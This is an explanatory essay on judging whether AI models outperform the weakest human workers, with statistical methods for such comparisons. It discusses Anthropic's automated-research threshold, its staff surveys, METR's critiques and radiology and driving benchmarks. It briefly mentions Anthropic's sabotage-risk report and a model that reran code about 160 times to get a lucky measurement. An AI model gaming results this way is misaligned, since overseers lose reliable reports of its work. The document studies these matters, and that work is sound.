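AI developers compare their models with junior staff partly because their safety policies depend on the result. In early 2026, Anthropic's policy had a threshold for AI research and development, which a model would reach if it could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher" at the company. In the system card, or testing report, for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic explained that a model that did AI research by itself might speed up progress so much that the company could no longer assess the risks, and that it might soon manage other kinds of research too. Once a model reached the threshold, Anthropic would have to guard it against theft and show how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing unintended goals.

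This standard is harder to meet than outperforming the weakest recruit. A model could do nine-tenths of a new researcher's tasks better than anyone at that level and still not automate the job. Anthropic's recruits are also presumably strong for the field, so a model that can't replace them might still outperform many researchers elsewhere.

### Tests that the models outgrew

Anthropic first used research tasks to try to judge whether a model matched entry-level staff. For each task, it estimated how long an expert would need to reach a given result.

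| Task | Result to reach | Expert time | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed up a program for AI chips | 300 times faster | 40 hours | 427 times (190 with the standard tools) |
| Speed up the training of a small language model | 4 times faster | 4–8 hours | 34 times |
| Forecast a time series, hard version | error below 5.3 | 40 hours | 5.86 |

Opus 4.6 passed most of these tests, and Anthropic decided that the tests could no longer show that a model was below the threshold. A model that fails one of them probably can't do the job, but a model that passes may still be unable to, because the test tasks are well defined and easy to score, while much of a researcher's work is neither.

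Anthropic ran each test 30 times and in most cases reported the best score. That makes sense for a safety test, which should measure what a model can do at its best. But if scores follow a bell curve, the best of 30 attempts is on average about two standard deviations above the mean, so comparing these results with an employee's ordinary work would favor the model.

### The survey of 16 staff

Because the tests were no longer informative, Anthropic relied mainly on its own staff's opinions. It asked 16 technical employees whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months if given better tools and supporting software. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do the job.

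Anthropic then contacted the five who hadn't chosen the lowest answer. Several had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with that choice, such as that the model probably couldn't handle week-long tasks even with human help. According to Anthropic, all five had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection. It reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

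The employees explained their doubts in comments. Some thought the model had enough "raw power", since it sometimes finished a week of entry-level work in less than a day with some human guidance. But it struggled to manage a vague week-long task by itself, revise a plan when new information came in, and weigh the organisation's priorities. The employees estimated that the model raised their own productivity by 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%. Differences in their work and in how they guessed probably explain some of that spread.

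Anthropic called its case that Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold "more tenuous than for any previous model", and expected that models would probably cross it soon. It also published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, as its policy would have required if the model had reached the threshold.

### METR's criticisms

Anthropic used the survey again in its February 2026 Risk Report to argue that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low. METR (2026) reviewed that argument in May and found that the evidence didn't establish the conclusion. One problem was that Anthropic had miscounted the answers. One of the five employees it contacted never directly answered the question again, so the correct result was 15 answers below 50% and one missing.

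METR expected Anthropic to correct this and published a second version of its review that accounted for the correction. *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) still lists several weaknesses in the survey, most of which resemble known problems with rating employees.

The sample was small. Even if the 15 employees were a random sample and answered independently, none out of 15 is compatible with up to about 18% of all technical staff believing that the model met the threshold. The original five out of 16 is compatible with 11% to 59%. A larger survey would narrow these ranges, but it wouldn't correct a mistake that most of the staff share. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger Mowshowitz quotes the AI policy researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who saw "clear potential for groupthink and professional/social pressure" in an internal survey.

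METR considered the answer options a bigger problem than the sample size. The lowest option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who put the chance at 1% had to give the same answer as someone who put it at 45%. If all 16 people had thought the chance was 40%, Anthropic could still have reported that nobody believed the model met the threshold. METR recommended adding an option for a chance below 1%, or letting people enter any percentage. The federal cap on high ratings similarly hides differences between people when it leaves most of the workforce in one middle level.

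The survey's wording may also have led respondents to rate the model lower. Anthropic told them at the start that the survey was one of its main inputs for deciding whether the model needed stricter safeguards. The key question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months. Supervisors give different ratings when the ratings have official consequences, and the school principals who avoided low ratings did so partly because each low rating created work. A "yes" would likewise have created work for Anthropic. METR considered the wording a minor issue and didn't think it was wrong to mention the survey's purpose.

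The follow-up is harder to judge. Anthropic had a good reason for it, because contradictory answers often mean that someone misread a question, but it checked only the answers that implied higher risk. Suppose eight of 16 employees believe a model meets the threshold, and two believers and two doubters misread the question and give the wrong answer. Six believers and two doubters would then answer "yes", so the total would still be correct at eight. Correcting only the mistaken "yes" answers would lower it to six, while checking everyone would keep it at eight.

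People may also feel more pressure in a direct conversation than in a survey. METR saw only summaries of the five follow-ups and found no sign of strong pressure in them.

Finally, METR doubted that staff can accurately judge an AI's effect on their work, because developers in its own 2025 trial had thought AI was saving them time when it was slowing them down. It was especially sceptical about people who had spent little time with the model. Anthropic's earlier surveys had focused on heavy users, who know a model well but may have work that is unusually easy to automate. This time it deliberately included other staff, and accepted that some of them would know the model less well. Employers face the same trade-off when they need a second rater for an agent whom only one supervisor knows.

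### How much the survey showed

METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied on its own tests and on months of use with no credible report that the model had largely automated a dangerous field of research. Without such outside evidence, METR would probably have disagreed.

The survey does support the weaker claim that most staff didn't think the model could replace an entry-level researcher in their area. Anthropic had set no pass mark in advance, but it expected a model at the threshold to get many "yes" answers across most or all areas of its research. Five "yes" answers out of 16 wouldn't have met that description even before the follow-up. Anthropic published the original answers so that readers could judge for themselves.

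The survey responses are much weaker evidence of how the model compared with the company's weakest researchers. Each respondent had to imagine an entry-level researcher, and one may have pictured an excellent recruit and another a struggling one. Two respondents could therefore agree about the model and still answer differently. This adds to the usual disagreement between supervisors, which occurs even when they rate the same worker.

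### A different threshold

Anthropic had changed the threshold by April 2026, when it assessed a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview. To meet the new threshold, a model had to be able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or dramatically accelerate AI progress, for example by doubling its pace.

The second condition covers a danger that METR also raised in its review. AI could speed up research enormously without replacing everyone, for instance by running all the experiments while people chose the direction. But neither condition compares the model with an individual junior researcher. A model could match every recruit and still be unable to replace senior staff, or it could double the pace of progress without being able to do any one person's whole job.

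In its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, Anthropic reports asking 18 staff whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. One thought it already could, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so with three months' work on the supporting software. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the answers with the respondents, as had happened before, but it didn't hold those discussions this time.

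Five out of 18 staff answered "yes" about Mythos Preview, almost the same share as the five out of 16 who initially did so about Opus 4.6, although Anthropic considered Mythos Preview a large step up in ability. Surveys this small could easily miss a real change. If the share of all staff who would answer "yes" had risen from 30% to 50%, two surveys of this size would have had less than a one-in-four chance of showing a statistically significant difference.

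Anthropic gave the survey less weight than before. It concluded that Mythos Preview was below the threshold mainly because staff had used it extensively and it didn't seem close to replacing them, particularly the senior ones. The company's Responsible Scaling Officer, who applies the policy, made this judgement after talking to employees and watching their research progress. Anthropic acknowledged that it was difficult to show outsiders the basis for the judgement. In appraisal terms, this is an overall rating by a single rater. The officer could draw on many people's experience, but nobody can check how closely a second officer would have agreed.

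To illustrate the judgement, Anthropic described some of the model's failures. In one case, the model gave two confident but contradictory explanations of how a piece of software worked, when a single test would have settled the question. In another, it ran about 160 more experiments, mostly repeating the same code to get a lucky measurement. These habits would be worrying in a researcher, but Anthropic chose the cases because they showed the model's limits, and it gave no comparable sample of its new recruits' mistakes. Such a sample matters because human work also fails review. In METR's study of code reviews, reviewers rejected about a third of the human-written changes that projects had already accepted.

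Anthropic's staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive on average. Anthropic argued that this didn't mean progress was four times as fast, because researchers also need computing power to try out their ideas. It estimated that doubling the pace of progress would take a productivity gain roughly ten times as large as the one it had observed. If progress grows as a fixed power of researchers' output, and a 40-fold gain doubles its pace, then a fourfold gain makes it only about 1.3 times as fast.

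Anthropic also investigated early claims that the model had made major research contributions by itself. The contributions were real, but smaller than they first appeared or different in kind, and in some cases the model had executed a person's plan well. A company that examines its most impressive successes should expect some to look less impressive, much as the highest scores in a workforce fall when measured again. Anthropic noted that checking only the positive claims could have biased its findings.

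### From surveys to the pace of research

In June Anthropic described Claude Mythos 5 as "well below the capability level of our human engineers". In September it reached a similar conclusion about the next version, Claude Mythos 5.1, but no longer cited a staff survey. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that version relies on the company's daily use of the model, its measures of the pace of progress, and an internal test called CoBench.

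In CoBench, a model is given the code, logs, messages and documents that existed at a past date and has to find the cause of a problem that Anthropic's engineers later solved. An AI grader compares the model's answer with the cause the engineers found. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score at least 85%, and Mythos 5.1 scored lower.

This test is closer to real work than most, but the 85% is Anthropic's estimate, not a score that its employees achieved. The company's engineers have collectively solved every problem in the test, but an individual junior engineer might solve far fewer. If the weakest engineers would score 40%, a model that scored 60% would outperform them at this kind of diagnosis but remain well below the mark for replacing the whole staff.

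METR also tested Mythos 5.1. The model did particularly well in a contest to speed up language model training, where feedback is clear and frequent, but it performed below expert level on open-ended research and conceptual argument. METR suspected that the model couldn't fully automate AI research or drastically accelerate it.

By then, the policy depended on how fast the company as a whole was moving. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) addresses this question, and METR had far more access for it than for its review of the survey. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small METR team spent 11 weeks examining employee surveys and data on models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice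 as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI.

The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other developers are included. Most of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, so it leaves out much of the vague, long-running work that staff had found the models worst at. Readers can't check the estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

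Because the estimate is so close to two, whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold depends on the threshold's exact wording. If AI caused 80% of a doubling, AI alone raised the pace to about 1.8 times its earlier level, which falls short of the "sustained, AI-attributable 2× acceleration" that Anthropic looked for in September. But Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reads the July version of the policy as requiring only that progress has doubled and that AI is a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, concludes that Anthropic has apparently already crossed that threshold.

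Anthropic's own statements had moved in that direction. In August it said in a public report that AI was accelerating its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure might plausibly exceed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. In early November, according to Cotra, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

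Days later it released Claude Mythos 5.2 and judged that the model didn't trigger the policy's provisions on automated research. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects to that decision and describes the company's assessments as "a function of vibes", though he thinks they usually lead to good decisions.

None of this evidence shows whether a 2026 model is better than Anthropic's weakest researcher. The company's two surveys asked most directly about entry-level replacement, and most respondents said no both times. The later evidence concerns the research staff as a whole, so a model could outperform the weakest researchers without any of the reported measures showing it.

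### OpenAI's research intern

In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had achieved its goal of an "automated research intern", which sounds closer to the low end of a workforce. The same month, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 was far from replacing its researchers. The two judgments are compatible because an intern does much less than a full research staff.

Anthropic has an incentive to find that a model falls short of its threshold, because reaching it brings obligations. OpenAI had an incentive to find that it had hit the target it had announced. An employer should be as cautious about either finding as about a supervisor's rating that affects the supervisor's own workload or bonus.

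OpenAI published more specific figures in November in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). It estimated that when researchers gave its agents research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed 46% without help in October, up from 23% in March. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

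The two-to-four-hour figure describes the size of a task, not how many interns could complete it, so the agents' 46% success rate does not show whether they would beat a weak intern. If a good intern would finish 80% of such tasks and a weak one 30%, the agents would beat only the weak one. If the weak intern would finish 60%, the agents would lose to both.

The overall success rate also depends on which tasks the researchers hand over. If agents succeeded on 79% of easier tasks and 25% of harder ones, raising the share of easier tasks from 39% to 70% would increase their overall success rate from 46% to 63% without any improvement in the agents. The rise since March could therefore partly reflect a change in the mix of tasks. It could also understate the improvement, if researchers came to trust the agents and gave them harder work.

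The comparison also depends on how much time the intern has. An intern who hasn't finished after four hours can ask a colleague and continue the next day, and by the end of the summer may be doing tasks they couldn't do in the first week. Suppose a weak intern finishes 40% of the tasks within four hours and 75% within two days, with some help. The agents' 46% beats the first figure but not the second. The agents are then the better choice for a researcher who needs an answer this afternoon, but if the researcher can wait until the end of the week, the intern will complete more of the work, using some of a colleague's time.

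## How should an organisation test the claim?

The support centre can test its AI against its weakest agents by having both answer the same customer queries and having graders score the replies without knowing who wrote them. The example below uses 400 queries and 100 of the centre's 200 agents. As before, the agents' true scores average 70 with a standard deviation of 8.1, so the true 10th percentile is 59.7. The centre doesn't know these figures and has to estimate them.

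### One comparison, chosen in advance

Before anyone sees a result, the centre should write down which reading of the claim it is testing. An AI with a true score of 57 beats the average of the weakest tenth but not the 10th percentile, so if the centre chose the comparison afterwards, it could choose the one that favours the AI. Here the main test is whether the AI scores above the 10th percentile.

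The plan should also name the AI version. Suppose the centre tries five versions, each exactly as good as an agent at the 10th percentile and each with a 2.5% chance of passing by luck. The chance that at least one passes is 12%. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for how to report AI tests, recommends that evaluators explain how they handled multiple comparisons and optional stopping (ending a test when the results look good), which analyses they planned beforehand, and how they chose the sample size.

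### The same queries for the AI and the agents

The test should use queries drawn at random from recent traffic, including those the AI would normally pass to a person. The centre divides its 400 queries into ten sets of 40, with the same mix of query types in each. Each agent answers one set, chosen at random, and the AI answers all ten.

Radiologists have used a similar design. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2025), in *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening*, compared an AI with 1,258 people who read mammograms for the NHS. Each person had read at least one of ten 60-patient test sets as part of routine quality checks, and the AI read all ten. This based the AI's result on 600 cases without requiring any person to read that many.

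If the AI and the people get different cases, a gap between their results may come from the cases. *Interpretable Prostate Cancer Detection using a Small Cohort of MRI Images* (2026) reports that an AI found 95.2% of cancers while five radiologists found 82.7% on average. But the AI and the radiologists read different scans, so the paper presents the comparison as descriptive only. The radiologists' 22 cases may have been harder.

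The centre can easily give the same written queries to the AI and the agents. On a live call, what the customer says next depends on the first answer, so the centre would need to use actors who play customers from a script or assign real calls at random to the AI and the agents. Random assignment is fair on average, but it requires more calls, because some agents will get harder ones by chance.

### A random sample of agents

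The centre should choose the 100 agents at random instead of asking for volunteers, because people who doubt their own work have the most reason to stay away. If the 10 weakest declined, the 10th percentile would rise from 59.7 to 62.9, making the standard for the AI about three points too high. The centre can reduce refusals by paying agents for their time and storing scores under code numbers that managers can't trace.

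It should still report how many agents declined. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, requires developers to state how many people took part in a human baseline, what qualifications they had and how the developer recruited them. It also covers any important differences between the test the people took and the one the AI took.

### Grading the replies

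Graders should receive the AI's and the agents' replies shuffled together, in a standard layout and without names or timestamps. After grading, they can guess which replies came from the AI so that the centre can estimate how much bias remained despite the blinding.

A single grader's score for a single reply is likely to be rough. In *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (2026), three people scored how closely an AI system had reconstructed human researchers' work, on a scale from 0 to 4. Over 20 examples, the average of the three scores had a reliability of 0.72. By the Spearman–Brown formula, one grader's scores would have a reliability of about 0.46, and reaching 0.9 would take 11 graders. These figures ignore consistent differences in how strict the graders are, so they hold only if the same people grade everything.

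The centre can use two graders per reply instead of 11, because it averages each agent's score over 40 replies and most grading errors cancel out. It can rotate the graders so that each one marks some of the AI's work and some of every agent's.

A small trial run with agents who aren't in the main study would reveal problems with the scoring form. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends using such a pilot to check whether graders agree, whether the form matches expert judgement and whether scores bunch at the top or bottom. Bunching at the bottom would be especially harmful here, because if every poor reply gets a zero, the organisation can't use the scores to tell a weak agent from a much weaker one.

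### How many agents does the centre need?

The standard error of an estimate is its typical distance from the true value. For an average it is the standard deviation divided by √n, where n is the number of people. A low percentile is harder to locate, because few people score near it. Roy, Laprise and Gachon (2016), in *Sampling errors of quantile estimations from finite samples of data*, drew 15,000 random samples of each size from a bell curve and measured how much the estimated percentiles varied. For the 10th percentile, their result is

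standard error ≈ 1.71 × standard deviation ÷ √n

With the original standard deviation of 10 points, the standard error of the estimated 10th percentile is 3.8 points for 20 workers and 1.2 points for 200. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, so an estimate of 57.2 from 20 workers has an interval from 49.7 to 64.7, or roughly the 2nd to the 30th percentile. Estimating the 10th percentile to within 2 points (0.2 standard deviations) with 95% confidence takes about 280 workers.

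The centre can manage with fewer if it trusts the bell curve. It can then compute the 10th percentile from the mean and standard deviation of all the scores, which uses information from every agent and not just those near the bottom. Ohuma and Altman (2018), in *Design and other methodological considerations*, give the standard error of a percentile estimated this way as

standard deviation × √((1 + z²/2) ÷ n)

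where z is the percentile's distance from the mean in standard deviations. For the 10th percentile, z is −1.28 and the multiplier falls from 1.71 to 1.35, so about 175 workers are enough instead of 280. The saving is risky in this case, since the claim is about the low end and the low end may not follow a bell curve. Medical laboratories face the same choice when they set the lower limit of a normal test result. For methods that assume nothing about the shape of the distribution, *Reference ranges for clinical electrophysiology of vision* gives 120 people as the recommended minimum.

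A simpler test is to count how many workers the AI beats. If the AI were exactly at the 10th percentile of a large workforce, each randomly chosen worker would have a 10% chance of scoring below it, and it would beat five or more out of 20 workers only 4% of the time. So with 20 workers, the AI has to beat at least five, or 25%, before the centre can conclude that it is above the 10th percentile. With 200 workers, it has to beat at least 28, or 14%. This test doesn't assume that scores follow a bell curve. Shieh (2020), in *Comparison of alternative approaches for difference, noninferiority, and equivalence testing*, points out that such tests are less powerful when scores do follow a bell curve, and provides exact tests for that case.

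All these figures assume that the workers are a sample from a much larger group, but the centre has only 200 agents. If it tests all of them and the claim concerns only them, the remaining uncertainty comes from measuring each agent imperfectly. Galvao, Hounyo and Lin (2026) work out the theory for this situation in *Quantiles of Heterogeneous Coefficients in Observed Populations*. They point out that estimating a percentile doesn't require knowing who occupies it. Agents near the 10th percentile may swap places each time the centre measures them, while the percentile itself hardly moves. But if the centre wants to compare the AI with the agents it might hire next year, the present 200 are again a sample, and the larger standard errors apply.

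### Separating weak agents from hard queries

Each grade in the study depends on several things at once:

grade = overall average + agent + query + grader + agent's fit with the query + grading slip

A mixed model is a statistical method that estimates how much each of these contributes to the variance. It relies on overlap in who answers and who grades. Because ten agents answer each query, the model can separate the effect of a hard query from that of a weak agent. Having two graders mark each reply also lets it separate grading errors from bad replies. If each agent answered different queries and had a different grader, the model couldn't separate these effects, however many grades there were.

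Suppose the model gives these estimates.

| Source of variation in one grade | Variance |
|---|---|
| Differences between agents | 65 |
| Difficulty of the query | 150 |
| Strictness of the grader | 20 |
| How well this agent handles this query | 200 |
| Grading slips | 80 |

Differences between agents account for only about an eighth of the variance in a single grade. The difficulty of the queries largely drops out, because the ten sets have the same mix and agents with the same set face the same queries. Strictness drops out if the graders rotate. The last two sources remain, and they shrink as each agent answers more queries:

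error variance = (200 + 80 ÷ graders per reply) ÷ queries per agent

With two graders and 40 queries, the error variance is 6, which pushes the estimated 10th percentile down a little.

| Queries per agent | Reliability | 10th percentile of the recorded scores |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.58 | 56.4 |
| 20 | 0.84 | 58.8 |
| 40 | 0.92 | 59.2 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 59.7 |

With five queries per agent, the standard for the AI would be more than three points too low. Testing more agents wouldn't help, because the error widens the spread of scores by the same amount however many agents take part. The centre can correct the estimate by calculating the 10th percentile from the model's variance between agents, 65, instead of the variance of the recorded scores.

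The formula also helps the centre decide how to use its graders' time. Forty grades per agent could mean 20 queries with two graders each or 40 queries with one. The error variance is 12 in the first case and 7 in the second, so adding queries improves precision more than adding a second grader. The centre still needs two graders on some of the replies to estimate the grading slips. If agents are scored on randomly assigned live calls instead, the 150 points for difficulty are added to the error, and each agent would need 65 calls for a score as precise as one from 40 shared queries.

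The model estimates the AI's ability separately, rather than treating the AI as one more agent drawn from the workforce. Akben and colleagues used this type of model to compare GPT-4o with thousands of people on two tests of recognising emotions. The tests needed no graders because each photograph had one accepted answer. On the newer test, the variance between photographs was more than twice the variance between people (0.88 against 0.34). The model placed GPT-4o 1.9 between-person standard deviations above the average person, which would be the 97th percentile if ability follows a bell curve. GPT-4o's raw accuracy, 0.83, was just below the 95th percentile of people's scores. Its rank is higher in the model because the model removes the luck that lifted some people's scores above GPT-4o's.

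### Choosing the weakest agents on one set and testing them on another

An organisation that wants to compare the AI with the average of the weakest tenth needs to identify those agents. If the centre picks the agents with the lowest scores and then uses those same scores in the comparison, it counts their bad luck as poor work. To avoid this, it can split each set of 40 queries at random into two halves, using the first only to choose the lowest-scoring tenth and the second only to compare those agents with the AI on the same queries. Different graders should mark the two halves, so that a grader who dislikes an agent's writing style doesn't affect both.

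| Group and queries | Average score |
|---|---|
| Lowest tenth, on the queries used to choose them | 54.6 |
| Same agents, on the other queries | 57.0 |
| The truly weakest tenth | 55.9 |

The bad luck doesn't affect the second half, but some of the chosen agents still don't belong in the weakest tenth, so the group's average is 1.1 points too high.

The centre can estimate the true average of the weakest tenth from its own data. The correlation between agents' scores on the two halves, here 0.84, is the reliability of a 20-query score. The chosen agents average 13.0 points below the mean on the second half. If scores follow a bell curve, dividing this gap by the square root of the reliability gives the gap for the truly weakest tenth. The result is 13.0 ÷ 0.92 = 14.1 points, which puts their average at 55.9. Swapping the two halves and averaging the results makes better use of the data.

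The adjusted figure suits a general claim about weak workers, but the unadjusted one is better for deciding whether to replace the agents a test like this would single out.

### Placing an AI among individual radiologists

Radiology studies often compare an AI with the average of the human readers, which can hide how it compares with each one. *External Validation of an Upgraded AI Model for Screening Ileocolic Intussusception* describes a test of an AI that looks for a bowel blockage in children's X-rays. The AI correctly cleared 81.7% of the cases without the blockage, while three radiologists cleared 77.1% on average. Individually, they cleared 55%, 87.2% and 89%. The AI beat the average because one radiologist did badly, and the other two scored higher than the AI, though not by a statistically significant amount.

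Taib and colleagues had enough readers to place their AI precisely. On an accuracy scale that runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for a perfect judge, the AI scored 0.942 and the human readers averaged 0.878. The paper includes a heat map of individual readers' results but doesn't report what share of them the AI outperformed. Its published standard deviation of 0.029 describes the differences between the ten test sets, so it can't fill the gap. (Lunit, the company that makes the AI, funded the research but had no part in producing it.)

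An older study did report how an AI ranked among radiologists. According to Physics World's *Artificial intelligence versus 101 radiologists*, the AI was more accurate than 62 of the 101, but less accurate than the best radiologists in every dataset. If the 101 were a random sample, the AI would be between the 52nd and 71st percentile of all radiologists.

Having many human readers can't make up for having too few cases, because the AI is a single reader and only more cases can make its result more precise. AuntMinnie's *AI on par with breast radiologists for reading test cases* reports a comparison with 552 readers, in which the AI found 84% of cancers and the readers found 90%. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but the researchers said the test sets were too small to show that the two were equivalent.

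### The margin and the rule for passing

A study that finds no significant difference between the AI and the humans may have been too small to detect one, so the result doesn't show that the AI is as good. A non-inferiority test avoids this problem. Before the study, the researchers set a margin, which is the largest shortfall in the AI's performance that wouldn't matter. The AI passes only if the whole confidence interval for its shortfall lies below the margin.

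*Artificial intelligence and radiologists in pancreatic cancer detection* (2025) is a good example. Sixty-eight radiologists from 12 countries and an AI judged the same 391 patients' scans, and tissue samples and at least three years of follow-up established who had cancer. The researchers set a margin of 0.05 in advance, on the same accuracy scale as in the mammography study. The AI scored 0.92 and the radiologists averaged 0.88, so it passed easily. It also passed the next planned test, which was whether it was better than the average radiologist.

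Non-inferiority is the wrong test for a claim that an AI outperforms weak workers. With a margin of 2 points, an AI with a true score just above 57.7 would count as non-inferior to the 10th percentile, even though it would outperform only about 6% of the centre's agents. A margin makes sense if the centre wants to know something else, such as whether a much cheaper AI is close enough to its weakest acceptable agent. The centre would then set the margin by judging how large a difference customers would notice.

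The organisation can accept the claim if the 95% confidence interval for the AI's lead over the corrected 10th percentile lies entirely above zero. With half the workforce answering 40 queries each, the standard error of the 10th percentile is about 1.2 points. The standard error of the AI's average over 400 queries is about 0.8 points. The standard error of the lead is therefore √(1.2² + 0.8²), or about 1.4 points, so the AI needs an estimated lead of about 2.8 points.

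An AI whose true score is at the 11th percentile would fail the test about 95% of the time, even though the claim is true of it. To have an 80% chance of passing, the AI needs a true score of about 63.6, which is the 21st percentile. The centre should calculate these chances before it starts testing. If it expects the AI to be only slightly better than the centre's weakest agents, it needs to test more agents, use more queries or do both.

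The study takes a lot of staff time. It produces 4,400 replies and 8,800 grades. At ten minutes for each human reply and three minutes for each grade, agents spend about 670 hours and graders 440. Together that is roughly half a year of one person's work, which is still small compared with the jobs of 20 agents.

### Rare, severe mistakes

Rare but severe mistakes barely change an average score. If the AI reveals another customer's personal data in one conversation out of 200, and each such reply scores 0 instead of 70, its average falls by 0.35 points. Before the study, the centre should list the mistakes it considers severe and set a limit on them, then count them separately from the average.

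Counting severe mistakes takes many more conversations than measuring an average. If the AI makes no severe mistakes in 400 replies, its true rate could still be as high as 0.75%, with 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate of 0.5% takes about 600 replies with no severe mistakes. Individual human agents are even harder to measure, since an agent with a 0.5% rate would make an average of 0.2 severe mistakes in 40 replies. The centre would have to pool the weakest agents' results and probably add several years of complaints records.

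The organisation can also build a second test full of dangerous situations, such as callers who impersonate other customers. Mammogram test sets are built this way, and 27% of the breasts in the ten sets had cancer. Results from this second test shouldn't go into the main average, because dangerous calls are much rarer in real work. People may also behave differently in it. Taib and colleagues note that readers who know a test contains many cancers may flag more cases than usual, which is unlikely to affect an AI.

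Even when the AI and the agents make severe mistakes equally often, the consequences can differ. If 200 agents each mishandle 1% of refund requests, they will do so in different ways, such as forgetting a deadline or mistyping an amount. An AI might handle 99% of requests perfectly but always refuse customers who are closing the account of someone who has died. Both would make about 100 mistakes in 10,000 requests, but the AI's mistakes would all affect the same group of people, and a customer who called again would get the same wrong answer. With human agents, the second call would probably go to somebody who knew the rule.

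The mammogram study measured something close to this. The AI failed to locate 13 of 328 cancers, and people found those 13 hard too. On average, a human reader missed 17% of all the cancers, but 63% of readers missed the typical cancer among the 13. Two people who read that typical case separately would both miss it 39% of the time, while a second run of the same AI would presumably miss it again.

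A different AI may not help either. The Radiological Society of North America describes an evaluation of 1,537 mammogram algorithms in which the ten best all missed one woman's invasive cancer and all flagged another woman's harmless calcium deposits.

If the centre runs the AI five times on each of 400 queries, it gets 2,000 replies, but it should calculate the standard error from the 400 queries because the AI may repeat the same mistake on each run. A type of request that makes up 1% of traffic has a 67% chance of being absent from 40 random queries, and a 2% chance of being absent from 400. Repeated mistakes are also easier to fix. Once the centre finds the faulty rule, a single correction may stop all 100 mistakes, while 200 agents would each need retraining.

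### A pass mark that doesn't depend on current staff

The centre could set a minimum standard and test the AI against that, which would avoid having to find its weakest agents. Professional licensing exams often use a method that the psychologist William Angoff described in 1971. Judges who know the job imagine a person who is only just good enough to do it, and estimate the chance that this person would answer each question correctly. The pass mark is the average of all the estimates.

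At the support centre, three judges might make these estimates for four queries.

| Query | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password reset | 95% | 90% | 90% |
| Refund outside the usual rules | 60% | 70% | 50% |
| Outage, angry caller | 55% | 65% | 40% |
| Suspected fraud | 50% | 75% | 40% |
| Average | 65% | 75% | 55% |

The average of the three judges is 65%. If a reply's score out of 100 is read as the percentage of the query it handled correctly, the pass mark is 65.

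Using a fixed mark removes many of the statistical difficulties. The centre no longer needs a random sample of agents, an estimated percentile or a correction for bad luck, and the mark doesn't change when weak agents leave. The AI's average would have a standard error of about 1 point, so a lead of 2 points would be enough. But strict graders become a bigger problem because they lower the AI's score without lowering the mark, whereas in a comparison with agents they lower both sides' scores.

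The pass mark also depends heavily on the judges. Their averages have a standard deviation of 10 points, so the average of three has a standard error of 5.8 points, which is larger than the error from estimating the 10th percentile with 20 workers. Ten judges who differed as much would reduce it to 3.2. Adding judges can't correct a mistake they all share, and experienced staff may all picture somebody better than "only just good enough". Anthropic's employees had a similar problem when each had to imagine an entry-level researcher.

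Judges can check their pass mark against real results. At this centre, 27% of agents have true scores below the mark of 65. The centre has to decide whether the mark is too high or those agents aren't good enough. If it keeps the mark, an AI with a true score of 63 would fail, although it does better than almost a fifth of the agents. The centre could reasonably conclude that the AI outperforms its weakest agents and that neither the AI nor those agents should answer customers without help.

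### "Careful and competent" drivers

UK law sets a standard of this kind for self-driving vehicles. The Automated Vehicles Act received royal assent on 20 May 2024, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. It requires safety principles that aim to make the vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* notes that this is already the legal benchmark for human driving.

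*Automated vehicles* (2026), a government consultation, proposes to set the standard at that of a "careful and competent" driver. The government considers this higher than the standard of an average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, distracted or skilled but careless. Beating the weakest tenth of drivers would be a much lower standard than either. In an earlier consultation, 56% of respondents supported "careful and competent" and 39% opposed it. Some opponents wanted a higher standard, while others doubted that the vehicles could reach this one.

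There is no agreed definition of a careful driver. People the government consulted mostly described behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and obeying traffic rules. Under the draft principles, assessors would likewise check whether a vehicle behaves as a careful driver would. The Dutch vehicle authority defines a careful driver more concretely, as someone good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. Researchers could at least test people who meet that definition.

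Crash records can't show whether a self-driving vehicle meets the standard of a careful human driver, because nobody has separate crash rates for careful drivers. The consultation cites research by the self-driving company Waymo, which found that its vehicles had 85% fewer serious-injury crashes over 56.7 million miles than human drivers would have had. The government takes this as evidence that such vehicles do better than an average driver.

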